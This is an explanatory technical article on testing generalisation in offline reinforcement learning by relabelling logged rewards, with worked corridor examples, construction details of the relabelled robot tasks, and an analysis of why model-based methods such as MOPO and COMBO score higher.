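# Testing generalisation in offline reinforcement learning by relabelling rewards

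## What is being tested, and why change the rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total of its future rewards. The agent usually learns by trial and error, most often in a simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, it must instead learn a rule for acting solely from a fixed log of what an earlier decision-maker did. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that this is appealing in clinical treatment, online teaching and recommendation because the environment consists partly of people, accurate simulators of people are hard to build, and an agent that experiments on patients while it is still learning can do serious harm.

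An agent trained offline may do well because it has learned which actions earn reward, or because it has copied behaviour that was already good. Researchers use reward relabelling to tell these apart. They keep the recorded states and actions, replace the recorded rewards with those of a different task, and train an agent on the altered log.

### The basic terms

An environment is usually described formally as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition dynamics T(s′ | s, a), a distribution d₀ over starting states, a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition dynamics give the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next.

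A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the offline problem as one where the goal stays the same but the agent has only a static dataset of transitions. Each transition (s, a, r, s′) consists of a state, the action taken there, the reward that followed and the next state. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the dataset. The support of the data distribution is the set of state-action pairs to which it gives positive probability. In practice people use "support" more loosely, for the pairs in the dataset and others close to them,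 since in a continuous state space hardly any pair occurs twice. After training, researchers run the finished policy in the environment and score it by its average return.

### Why an untried action can look best

Many methods learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. Q-learning, the textbook example, goes through the logged transitions and moves each Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over every action a′ available in the next state s′. Some of those actions never occur in s′ in the log, so the neural network's output for them is a guess based on whatever similar state-action pairs it was trained on.

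Suppose the next state has ten possible actions, each with a true value of 5. The log contains two of them, and the network estimates their values correctly. Its estimates for the other eight are spread uniformly at random between 3 and 7. These estimates are right on average, but the highest will typically be about 6.6, and the maximum selects it. This makes the target too high, and later updates pass the error back to earlier states.

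Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem "extrapolation error". An agent that can interact with its environment will try the overestimated action, observe the reward it actually gives, and lower the estimate. An offline agent can't make this correction because it can't try the action. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) adds that the error can reinforce itself. Because neural networks are smooth, raising the values of neighbouring actions can also raise the overestimated value, which raises the targets again.

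The damage can be severe. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a standard algorithm, DDPG, on logs from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One log held a million steps from a deliberately noisy training run, and another held a million steps by an expert. In a third experiment, two agents learned side by side from the same growing store of transitions, but only one of them chose the actions. In all three experiments, the agent that never acted did much worse than the one that supplied the data. The gap is most striking in the third, where both agents used the same algorithm and data. With the expert log, the agent soon drifted towards actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged.

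The usual remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions or states that the data do not cover. In one common form, the policy maximises Q(s, a) − Γ(s, a), where Γ(s, a) is a penalty that is large when data are scarce. In the example above, a penalty of 2 on the eight missing actions lowers the highest of their estimates to 4.6, so the policy chooses one of the two logged actions. Fujimoto and colleagues instead restrict which actions the policy can consider. A second network proposes only actions resembling those in the log, and the policy takes the best of them with at most a small adjustment.

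As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states, a pessimistic policy avoids thinly covered regions even when their true value is high. If one of the missing actions had really been worth 6.5, the penalty of 2 would have ruled it out too. Some researchers therefore look for alternatives, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) is one attempt to do without the penalty.

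It is still unclear how much pessimism itself is to blame when offline agents generalise badly. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, proved that, under certain conditions, even unlimited pessimism leaves behaviour optimal in unseen versions of a task if the pessimism respects the problem's symmetries. Milder pessimism that breaks those symmetries can fail. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and covers changes such as moving a robot arm's shoulder round a circle, so it does not settle what happens under a new reward. But their broader point, that the gaps in a log determine where the pessimism falls, also holds for new rewards.

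### Why the ordinary score is hard to read

The simplest way to learn from a log is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to imitate the logged actions and ignores the rewards. It can still outscore methods that use them. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compares it with five reinforcement learning methods on D4RL, a widely used collection of logs from simulated robots, where scores run roughly from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. On a Hopper log that combines a million steps by a fully trained policy with a million by a weaker one, behaviour cloning scored 111.9. The best of the five reinforcement learning methods scored 56.0, MOPO itself 23.7, and the other three 4.0 or less.

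Imitation does not always score so well. On another Hopper log, the full record of a policy's training, it scored 11.8 against MOPO's 67.5, and on the walking robot's version of the expert mixture it scored 6.4 against 66.6 for one reinforcement learning method. So the benchmark has some value, but a single high score can be ambiguous. When the data were collected for the same task on which the policy is scored, copying good data and learning from the rewards can lead to the same behaviour, and therefore the same score. Pessimism adds to the ambiguity because it can keep a policy close to good data even when the rewards are wrong, an effect researchers call survival instinct.

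When the task changes, copying the log no longer means doing the task well. For example, Yu and colleagues took a log of a simulated cheetah running and changed the rewards in it to favour jumping as well as running.

Such cases also matter in practice, because the owner of a log may want a policy for a purpose nobody had in mind when collecting the data. Yu and colleagues point out that data for the new purpose may be missing or hard to get.

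### Why a logged transition survives a change of reward

It may look like cheating to train an agent on rewards that nobody received. The justification lies in how a trajectory comes about. Its probability under a policy π is the product

d₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Given a state s and an action a, the next state s′ is sampled from the transition function T, which does not depend on the reward. The original reward affected the logged states and actions only by influencing which actions the behaviour policy chose. The tuple (s, a, r, s′) can therefore be relabelled as (s, a, r_new(s, a), s′), which is a genuine transition of the new task.

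This works only if the new reward can be computed from the logged data. A reward for height, for example, is unusable if nobody recorded height. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, explicitly assume that the reward function is available for any goal at any state. The rules for ending an episode also need care. If the old task stopped whenever the robot fell over, the log has no examples of a robot getting up, and relabelling the data with a reward for getting up will not add any.

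Relabelling also does not improve coverage. An agent pursuing the new task would have chosen other actions, so the relabelled data are off-policy, meaning that they come from a different policy than the one being learned. The learning method must be able to handle this mismatch, which also weakens the theoretical case for pessimism. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the error bound for a pessimistic method depends on how well the data cover the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. This is a modest requirement when the data came from a fairly good policy for the same task. But changing the reward changes the optimal policy without adding data, so the states and actions that the new optimal policy visits may be poorly covered.

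Relabelling began as a way for an agent to learn more from its own experience. Matthews and colleagues trace it to work by Kaelbling in 1993. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) made it popular by letting an agent that had missed its goal learn from the attempt as if the place it reached had been the goal. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues, 2020) and *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) extended the idea from goals to general reward functions. Unlike these methods, which look for a task that the recorded behaviour suits, a test of generalisation picks one that it suits badly.

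### Three ways to do better than the log

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 4 of a corridor of seven cells, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. It makes three moves, each one cell left or right. The original task rewarded moving right, and every logged run goes from cell 4 to cell 7. Relabelling changes the rewards to +1 for each step left and −1 for each step right, with no discounting. Every logged run then has a return of −3, as does a policy that copies the log. The best possible return is +3, for walking from cell 4 to cell 1.

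How an agent could get there depends on what else the log contains, and small changes to the log bring out the difference.

| What the log contains | Best logged return | Best return using logged steps only | What it takes to reach +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run in a hundred goes left all the way | +3 | +3 | Choosing the better logged behaviour |
| Runs start in cells 4, 3 and 2; each goes one step left, then two right | −1 | +3 | Stitching |
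| Every run goes right all the way | −3 | −3 | Extrapolation |

If one run in a hundred strays left, the log already contains the behaviour that earns the most under the new rewards. Plain behaviour cloning will almost always go right, because most logged runs do. An agent that computes each run's return under the new rewards and imitates only the best run will go left, but it uses the rewards only to choose which run to copy.

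Long tasks make this kind of luck rare. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of job scheduling learned from random solutions, gives the probability that a random policy produces a complete optimal trajectory as the product of one over the number of available actions at each step. With two actions at each step, the probability is one in eight for three moves and about one in a million for twenty, so useful single steps are far more common than complete good runs.

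Stitching means joining parts of different logged trajectories into a new one, every step of which is in the data. In the table's middle row, the runs are 4, 3, 4, 5 and 3, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 2, 3. Each ends to the right of where it began and has a return of −1. But the log contains the steps from 4 to 3, from 3 to 2 and from 2 to 1, and Q-learning joins them without any special machinery. With one move remaining, going left from cell 2 is worth 1. With two remaining, going left from cell 3 is worth 1 + 1 = 2, and with three remaining, going left from cell 4 is worth 3. No run took two steps left in a row, but Q-learning passes values from one run to another through the cells they share. Levine and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot that could learn to make onion and carrot soup from experience with onion and meat soup and with carrot and cucumber soup.

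Trajectories in real logs seldom pass through exactly the same state. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) distinguishes exact stitching, where trajectories share a waypoint, from generalised stitching, where their waypoints do not match. Generalised stitching requires the agent to treat two similar states as the same, which makes it harder to distinguish from extrapolation.

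In the original corridor, with every run going right, neither method helps, because all the runs are equally bad and any path pieced together from logged steps leads right. Reaching +3 requires extrapolation, which means acting well in states, or with actions, outside the support. Here the agent must do both, since left is a new action in cell 4 and leads to cell 3, where the log contains no data. Mistakes in unfamiliar states tend to lead to more mistakes. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that imitates perfect actions and errs at a rate ε on states like those in its training data. Over H steps, its number of mistakes can grow in proportion to H²ε, compared with Hε if it could also get correct actions for the states it reaches itself. For a hundred steps and an error rate of one per cent, that is the difference between making a mistake at nearly every step and making about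 one in total.

Pessimism does not help in this corridor. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* shows that a classic form of pessimism amounts to giving the lowest possible reward to every state-action pair missing from the data. Going left then looks no better than going right, so the agent has no reason to go left.

Without pessimism, the result depends on what the agent assumes left does. If "left" and "right" are only labels, the log is equally consistent with a corridor where left moves the agent one cell back and one where left does nothing, so no algorithm can tell from the log which is true. But if an action is a push of variable strength, positive to the right and negative to the left, and the log contains pushes between 0.2 and 1, a model that fits a straight line to those pushes will predict that a negative push moves the agent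 left. In an ordinary corridor that prediction is correct, although the log contains no negative pushes.

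## How is a relabelled task built?

In the corridor, changing a sign in the reward was enough to create a new task. The published tests use simulated robots, and building such a test involves several choices that affect what the final score means. The jumping cheetah task from Yu and colleagues is a good example of the whole process.

### From a running log to a jumping task

The half-cheetah is a flat, two-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its state consists of 8 positions and 9 velocities, according to *Half Cheetah*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, the software that hosts the simulated robot. An action is six numbers between −1 and 1, one for each joint.

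Yu and colleagues first trained a policy to run. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. SAC stores its transitions in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of them. After a million steps, the researchers kept the entire buffer as their log, so it covers everything from the first clumsy movements to the most practised ones. The reward during this training was

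r_old = min(v_x, 3) − 0.1‖a‖²

Here v_x is the forward speed and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the six action values. The second term, called the control cost, discourages violent movement. (The paper actually prints "max" where this formula has "min", a discrepancy discussed below.) The new reward adds a term for height:

r_new = r_old + 15(z − z₀)

where z is the height of the body and z₀ its initial height.

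Suppose that in one logged transition the cheetah moves at 2.5 metres per second, all six action values are 0.5, and the body is 0.2 metres above its initial height. The control cost is 0.1 × 6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so the old reward is 2.35. The height term adds 15 × 0.2 = 3, so the new reward is 5.35 and the transition (s, a, 2.35, s′) becomes (s, a, 5.35, s′). If the body had been 0.2 metres below its initial height, the new reward would have been −0.65. The researchers repeat this calculation for all one million transitions.

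Next they add up the new rewards within each logged episode to get its return. The average of these returns is the batch mean, and the highest is the batch max. For the jumping task, the batch mean is −1,022.6 and the batch max is 1,808.6, so the typical logged episode does badly under the new reward. At 1,000 steps per episode, the log holds about a thousand episodes. A policy's score is an average over runs, so a policy that beats the batch max does better on average than the best logged episode.

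A policy can exceed the batch max, though, even if it uses only logged steps, as stitching in the corridor showed. Training an agent online with the new reward helps show how much room there is for improvement. Yu and colleagues report that online SAC gets well above the batch max on their relabelled tasks. They give actual figures for a separate test on simulated HIV treatment, without relabelling, where the best logged episode had a return of 15,986 and the agent trained online reached 25,716.

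Finally, the researchers use an offline algorithm to train a policy on the relabelled log, run the policy in the simulator and score it with the new reward. Ideally, the offline training doesn't use the simulator at all before this test. But Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) point out in *COMBO* that earlier methods of this kind, including MOPO, tuned their settings by trying policies out in the simulator. COMBO instead chooses its settings with a rule that needs only the log and the learned model.

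### Four published tasks

Besides the jumping cheetah, *MOPO* introduced a task for a four-legged robot called the ant. *COMBO* added one for a robot arm. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder version of the jumping task.

| Task | Where the log comes from | Reward after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-jump | Full SAC buffer, 1 million steps, trained to run | min(v_x, 3) − 0.1‖a‖² + 15(z − z₀) |
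| ant-angle | Full SAC buffer, 1 million steps, trained to run along the x-axis | v_x cos 30° + v_y sin 30° − control cost |
| sawyer-door-close | 50,000 transitions, half from an expert at opening a door and half from a policy about half as good | 1 if the door is closed, otherwise 0 |
| halfcheetah-jump-hard | 1 million steps of uniformly random actions | min(v_x, 3) − 0.1‖a‖² + 15z, but −3 whenever the angle of the front tip is 1 or more |

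The ant's original reward was v_x minus the control cost. The new reward is for speed in a direction 30 degrees from straight ahead. Because cos 30° is about 0.87, an ant that keeps running straight ahead still gets 87 per cent of its old speed reward. Turning to the new direction without slowing down would raise its speed reward by only 15 per cent, so the new task is quite close to the old one. At 60 degrees, an ant running straight ahead would keep half of the speed reward, and at 90 degrees it would keep none.

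Yu and colleagues also built versions at 45, 60 and 90 degrees. The highest episode return in the batch is 2,311.9 for the 30-degree task, 3,168.7 at 45 degrees, 1,953.7 at 60 and 838.8 at 90. The 45-degree figure is oddly high. An episode's return at 45 degrees should be only slightly above the average of its returns at 30 and 60, so a single log with the maxima above for 30 and 60 degrees could hardly contain an episode worth 3,168.7 at 45. Either that version used a different log or one of the numbers is wrong.

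For the door task, *COMBO* says in its main text that the original policies received a reward only when the door was open, but in its appendix that they received dense rewards, meaning graded feedback along the way. The discrepancy doesn't affect the new labels, because relabelling discards the old rewards, but it matters to anyone who wants to collect the same log again, since the two kinds of reward can produce different behaviour during training.

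The batch mean for closing the door is a 5 per cent success rate and the batch max is 100 per cent. No policy can beat 100 per cent, so the batch max is not a useful baseline here. The starting states in a task like this also need checking, because relabelling changes the reward but not their distribution. If an episode began with the door shut, an arm that did nothing would collect the reward immediately.

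### Minimum or maximum?

The appendix to *MOPO* prints the cheetah's speed term as max{v_x, 3} in both the old reward and the new one. Read literally, this term gives the cheetah 3 for standing still and increases with speed only above 3, without limit. In the main text, however, the researchers say they set the maximum velocity to 3, which is what min(v_x, 3) does. Zhai and colleagues reprint the formula with max and also describe 3 as the maximum velocity.

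In the worked example above, max would give an old reward of 2.85 and a new one of 5.85, instead of 2.35 and 5.35 under min. The gap is wider at other speeds. A cheetah running at 8 metres per second earns 3 for its speed under min and 8 under max.

The published returns are easier to explain with min. Zhai and colleagues list a return of 12,135, or about 12 per step, for the reference expert on the ordinary cheetah task, where speed has no cap. If the policy behind the jumping log had run nearly that fast under an uncapped reward, its body would have had to average about 0.7 metres below its initial height for its best relabelled return to be as low as 1,808.6. With a cap of 3, speed contributes at most 3,000 to an episode, so a batch max of 1,808.6 is unsurprising.

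This is not proof, because a policy that learned slowly might never have run fast. The README in Yu and colleagues' code release does not give the formula either. Min is the more likely reading, but anyone who reruns the task should check the reward function in the code before comparing scores.

### What the log has to record

The running and jumping rewards are computed from speed, height and actions, all of which are in the cheetah's log. A reward for stopping ten metres from the start would be harder to compute, because Gymnasium leaves the x-coordinate out of the cheetah's observations by default.

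The documentation for Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, describes the same omission for the one-legged hopper and notes that the simulator calculates the reward from the omitted coordinate. The old rewards therefore contain information about the robot's position that the logged states lack. Overwriting those rewards destroys this information, so it is safer to store the new rewards alongside them. Better still, whoever collects the log can record quantities that the agent never sees. In MushroomRL, another library of simulated tasks, *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper* lists the horizontal position as additional data, separate from the observations.

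The value z₀ could be either the height at which each episode began or one fixed number. Starting heights vary because Gymnasium adds random noise of up to 0.1 to the cheetah's starting positions. If z₀ is each episode's own starting height, whoever relabels the log has to look up the first state of each episode, and identical states from different episodes can receive different rewards. A difference of 0.1 in z₀ changes each reward by 1.5, or 1,500 over an episode of 1,000 steps. If z₀ is fixed, subtracting it shifts every episode's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Zhai and colleagues omit z₀ and write the term as 15z.

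The builder must also decide whether to give the algorithm the reward formula or only the relabelled transitions. For a fair comparison, every method should get the same information. The choice matters for methods that use a dynamics model, a learned predictor of the next state, to generate imaginary transitions. Such a method can calculate the reward for any state it generates if it has the formula, but otherwise it must learn to predict rewards from the labels, perhaps at heights that the logged cheetah never reached. The network in *MOPO* predicts the reward together with the next state, although Yu and colleagues note that this is unnecessary when the reward function is known. Zhai and colleagues assume that the reward function is known.

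### When the old task ended the episode

By default, an episode in MushroomRL's hopper environment ends when the hopper's height drops below 0.7 or its body tilts more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) either way. A log of these episodes would therefore be of little use for a task such as leaning far forward.

The last transition of such an episode is also flagged as terminal. The Q-learning target for a terminal transition is r alone, without the γ max Q(s′, a′) term, because nothing follows. If the new task lets the hopper continue, the old flag is wrong, since it sets the value of everything after that transition to zero. Removing the flag restores the missing term, but the log contains no transition that starts from s′, so the value there is a guess.

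The builder could keep the old stopping rule in the new task. The recorded termination flags are then correct, but the rule may have a different effect under the new reward. When most rewards are negative, a short episode loses less than a long one, so if episodes end when the agent falls, the best policy may be to fall over at once. An agent that learned to do this could look as if it had failed, even though it had learned the new task.

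The half-cheetah task avoids these difficulties because its episodes end only at the time limit, which is not a terminal state. The cheetah could have kept collecting rewards after step 1,000, so the last transition should not be flagged as terminal.

### Which behaviour goes into the log

A full replay buffer contains transitions from many policies, from nearly random to fairly skilled. A log collected only with the final policy would be narrower. For the cheetah, it would consist almost entirely of competent running, so an algorithm would have little information about how the body moves when it is high off the ground or badly off balance.

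The choice of data to relabel can favour one type of algorithm over another. On the ordinary benchmark logs, MOPO performed worse when a single half-trained policy had collected the data, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions were too uniform for its dynamics model to generalise. A full replay buffer suits such a model better, but it is also more likely to contain stretches of the new behaviour by accident, so it is less certain that a good policy has to go outside the data's support.

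The door log lies somewhere in between, with two policies and a twentieth as many transitions as the cheetah's. In the random log for halfcheetah-jump-hard, actions vary widely from one step to the next. But random actions seldom produce a coordinated stride, so a million of them may reach fewer useful states than a million steps of training.

Training details also affect the log. Zhai and colleagues report that they trained the running policy behind halfcheetah-jump with a learning rate of 0.00001, which is very low for SAC. Slower learning fills more of the buffer with weak behaviour, so two teams that follow the same procedure with different learning rates will get different logs under the same task name.

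The batch mean and batch max help show whether two papers used the same logs. *COMBO* reports the same values as *MOPO* for the jumping cheetah and the 30-degree ant, which strongly suggests that both used the same logs. Zhai and colleagues give neither figure for the jumping tasks, so it is harder to tell whether their scores are comparable with the earlier ones.

### Does the reward describe the behaviour that was wanted?

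The factor of 15 in the jumping reward determines how much speed the cheetah should give up for height. Each extra centimetre of height adds 0.15 to the reward at each step, as much as an extra 0.15 metres per second of speed below the cap. Keeping the body 20 centimetres above its initial height is therefore worth as much as running at the capped speed. With a factor of 1, those 20 centimetres would add only 0.2, so a policy that copied the running would lose little by ignoring the change, while a factor in the hundreds would make the running hardly count.

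MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Hopper*, a version of the hopper with several objectives, returns separate rewards for forward movement, jump height and control cost. Weights of 1, 0 and 0.001 give the ordinary hopper task. If a log records these rewards separately, researchers can relabel it by choosing new weights. They could also try several weights for height to find where copying the logged behaviour stops being good enough.

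A sensible weight does not guarantee the intended behaviour. At every step, the jumping reward increases with the cheetah's height, whether or not its feet leave the ground. Zhai and colleagues found that a cheetah trained with this reward can learn either to jump as intended or to get into postures that they call unhealthy and dangerous. They therefore changed the reward to −3 whenever the angle of the cheetah's front tip is 1 or more, which is about 57 degrees if the angle is in radians.

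The ant's reward has a similar gap. An ant running straight ahead at 4 metres per second receives 3.46 for its speed, the same as one running in the correct direction at 3.46 metres per second. Researchers therefore can't tell from the return which behaviour a policy has learned, and have to watch the ant run or measure its direction separately.

Zhai and colleagues' penalty closes one such gap, but halfcheetah-jump-hard also replaces the training log with a log of random actions. They attribute MOPO's poor result on this harder task to the penalty, which they think made its policy too cautious to run. The change of data could equally be responsible. Testing the penalised reward on the original running log, and the original jumping reward on the random log, could separate the two effects.

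## Why do methods with a learned dynamics model score higher?

In comparisons of offline methods on the jumping cheetah in 2020 and 2021, the methods that learned a dynamics model scored much higher than the others. MOPO averaged 4,016.6 and COMBO 5,308.7, while no method without a model averaged more than 1,069.9. The best logged episode had a return of 1,808.6. Later methods have overtaken both MOPO and COMBO on the standard benchmarks, but the comparison is still useful because the researchers also removed or replaced parts of their methods, which helps to show where the advantage came from.

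### What a model adds to the log

A method without a model updates its value estimates only at logged states. If the log contains no step to the left from cell 4 of the corridor, the method has no data on where that step leads. A dynamics model can predict this, as the straight line fitted to pushes of variable strength did, and the agent can then practise inside the model. It starts in cell 4, pushes left, lands in a simulated cell 3 and collects the new reward of +1. The method adds this simulated transition to its training data, and Q-learning treats it like a logged one.

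Yu and colleagues had several reasons to expect models to generalise well when they designed MOPO. A model learns from every transition, even when nearly all rewards are zero. It is trained with supervised learning, which is more stable than Q-learning, where the targets depend on the network's own estimates. Researchers also had well-developed methods for estimating the uncertainty of supervised predictions. Relabelling leaves the model's training data valid, since the dynamics do not depend on the reward.

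A learned model also carries a risk, because the policy trains on its wrong predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that an odd movement lifts the cheetah's body by 30 centimetres, the policy receives an undeserved 4.5 per step under the jumping reward. Training pushes the policy towards such errors, and they go uncorrected because the policy never tries the movements in the actual environment.

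### How MOPO penalises uncertainty

MOPO extends MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), an algorithm for agents that can collect new data. MOPO first trains seven neural networks on the log. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state and the reward. The mean is the prediction, and the variance measures how uncertain that prediction is. MOPO then tests the networks on 1,000 transitions held out from training and keeps the best five as an ensemble.

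MOPO then generates short simulated runs, called rollouts. Each starts from a logged state, and at every step one of the five networks, picked at random, predicts what happens next. Errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the previous one, and this is a reason to keep rollouts short. Yu and colleagues used 5 steps for the jumping cheetah and 25 for the ant.

Before storing a simulated transition, MOPO lowers its reward to

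r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. SAC then trains the policy on batches of 256 transitions, 5 per cent of them from the log and the rest from rollouts.

Suppose the penalty in the corridor is 0.5 for a left push and zero for a right push, which the log covers well. A step left then earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in simulation, compared with −1 for a step right, so the policy goes left. With a penalty of 2.5, a step left would earn −1.5 and the policy would keep going right. MOPO's policy can therefore move away from the data when the estimated error is small compared with the gain.

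MOReL, another model-based method from 2020, ends the simulation once uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that a graded penalty has an advantage because it lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

Yu and colleagues also changed the rollouts for the relabelled tasks. MOPO chose actions uniformly at random instead of with the policy it was learning, and this gave higher scores. They think random actions may explore unfamiliar states better.

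### What MOPO's theorem guarantees

The penalty comes from a bound on how much the model can mislead. Let η(π) be the expected return of policy π in the real environment and η̂(π) its expected return in the model, with the same reward function in both. The two can differ only because the model gets next states wrong. For a single step, Yu and colleagues define

G(s, a) = (expected V(s′) under the model) − (expected V(s′) in reality)

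where V is the true value of continuing with π. If the model predicts a next state worth 10 and the real one is worth 7, G is 3. The difference between the returns is

η̂(π) − η(π) = γ × (expected discounted sum of G along the policy's path in the model)

To prove this, Yu and colleagues imagine running the policy in the model for j steps and in the real environment from then on. Switching one step later changes the expected return by one term of the sum. Together, these changes add up to the difference between the policy's return in the model and its return in the real environment.

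Since V is unknown, G needs an upper bound. If rewards are at most r_max in size, values are at most r_max/(1 − γ) in size. The size of G is then at most r_max/(1 − γ) times a distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. Suppose u(s, a) is always at least this distance, and set λ = γr_max/(1 − γ). Let ε(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along the policy's path in the model. The penalised return, η̂(π) − λε(π), is then at most the true return η(π).

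MOPO maximises this lower bound. Theorem 4.4 in the paper guarantees that the resulting policy π̂ satisfies

η(π̂) ≥ max over all π of [η(π) − 2λε(π)]

The factor of 2 arises because the penalty subtracts λε(π) from the model's estimate of the return of any competing policy π, and that estimate may already be too low by up to λε(π).

Suppose that λ = 1, a running policy has a true return of 1,000 and an ε of 50, and a jumping policy has a true return of 4,000 and an ε of 1,000. The running policy's term is 900 and the jumping policy's is 2,000, so the theorem guarantees a return of at least 2,000. If the log contained less high movement and the jumping policy's ε rose to 2,000, its term would fall to zero and the guarantee would drop to 900. MOPO might still learn to jump, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

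The model should be accurate near the logged behaviour, so the theorem suggests that MOPO will do about as well as the behaviour policy or better. That is little help on a relabelled task such as jumping, where the behaviour policy does badly. Any improvement on that policy depends on how accurately the model predicts movements that the running cheetah seldom made.

The theorem also assumes an error estimate that is at least as large as the true error, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the networks' standard deviation comes with no such guarantee. They also choose λ by hand, using 1 for the cheetah and 2 for the ant. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theoretical λ would be 99 times the largest reward, so the penalty for a distance of only 0.02 would be almost twice the largest reward. The practical penalty is in different units, so the theoretical and hand-picked values of λ are not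 directly comparable, but the theorem's guarantee does not extend to the algorithm it inspired.

### How COMBO does without an uncertainty estimate

COMBO keeps the dynamics model and the rollouts but leaves the simulated rewards alone. It adapts conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method without a model. While fitting its value function, CQL lowers the values of a wide range of actions at logged states and raises those of the actions actually in the log. In *COMBO*, Yu and colleagues instead lower the values of state-action pairs that come from rollouts. At each update, the new value function Q minimises

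β(E_ρ[Q] − E_D[Q]) + ½E_f[(Q − target)²]

E_ρ is an average over simulated pairs, E_D is an average over the log, and E_f is an average over a mixture in which a fraction f of the data is logged. The second term is ordinary value learning, and β sets the amount of pessimism.

If the values sit in a simple table, the minimum has an exact formula. COMBO takes the usual target for each pair and subtracts

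β(ρ − d) / (fd + (1 − f)ρ)

where ρ and d are the pair's frequencies in the rollouts and in the log. For the relabelled tasks, Yu and colleagues used β = 1 and f = 0.5. If the same rollouts supply both averages, a pair that never occurs in the log loses 2, however rare it is in the rollouts. A pair that is equally common in both loses nothing, and one that is twice as common in the log gains about 0.67.

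This formula does not include the size of the model's error. If two state-action pairs were both missing from the log, COMBO would lower their values by the same amount, even if the model's prediction was accurate for one and very inaccurate for the other. Bad uncertainty estimates therefore can't harm COMBO, but it also can't benefit from good ones.

Yu and colleagues prove that, with a large enough β, COMBO's average value estimate at the starting states does not exceed the true average. They also give a condition under which COMBO is less pessimistic than CQL about the logged data, and they bound how far the new policy can fall below the behaviour policy. The bound has one term for limited data, multiplied by f, and another for model errors, multiplied by 1 − f, so a larger f puts more weight on the first and less on the second. The proofs assume finite sets of states and actions. A guarantee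 relative to the behaviour policy is again modest when that policy does badly on the new task.

COMBO is closer to CQL in practice than in theory. For the relabelled tasks, half of the states at which it lowers values come from the logged data, because Yu and colleagues found that including logged states made training more stable.

### Methods that stay close to the logged actions

Two other methods in the comparison, BEAR and BRAC, restrict the policy directly. BEAR trains a network to imitate the behaviour policy and requires the new policy's actions to stay within the range of actions that network produces. BRAC subtracts a penalty that grows as the new policy's action probabilities differ more from those of the behaviour policy. The BRAC-p variant applies the penalty only when updating the policy, while BRAC-v also applies it when learning values.

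BEAR, BRAC and CQL learn only at logged states. They can still stitch trajectories together, but discouraging unfamiliar actions does not fully protect them from unfamiliar states. *Conditional Flow Models for Offline Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about the half-cheetah, where a series of actions that each look well supported can eventually lead to states that the log hardly covers.

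BRAC has an additional problem on the jumping task. It penalises the new policy for moving away from the behaviour policy, which pulls the new policy towards poor behaviour because the typical logged episode scores badly there.

### The published scores

The table combines results from *MOPO* and *COMBO*. The returns are averages over several training runs with different random seeds. The door results are success rates.

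| Method | Learned model | Seeds | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle | sawyer-door-close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mean | | | −1,022.6 | 866.7 | 5% |
| Batch max | | | 1,808.6 | 2,311.9 | 100% |
| SAC | No | 3 | −3,588.2 | −966.4 | |
| BEAR | No | 3 | 16.8 | 1,658.2 | |
| BRAC-p | No | 3 | 1,069.9 | 1,806.7 | |
| BRAC-v | No | 3 | 871 | 2,333 | |
| CQL | No | 6 | 741.1 | 2,473.4 | 36.7% |
| MBPO | Yes | 3 | 2,971.4 | 13.6 | |
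| MOReL | Yes | 6 | 3,228.7 | 2,660.3 | 42.9% |
| MOPO | Yes | 6 | 4,016.6 | 2,530.9 | 65.8% |
| COMBO | Yes | 6 | 5,308.7 | 2,776.9 | 98.3% |

The seed counts for CQL, MOReL and COMBO come from the results table in *COMBO*, although its appendix gives three.

On the jumping task, all the methods with a learned dynamics model beat the best logged return, and none of the others do. COMBO's average is almost three times that return. Even MBPO, which was not designed for offline use, beats it.

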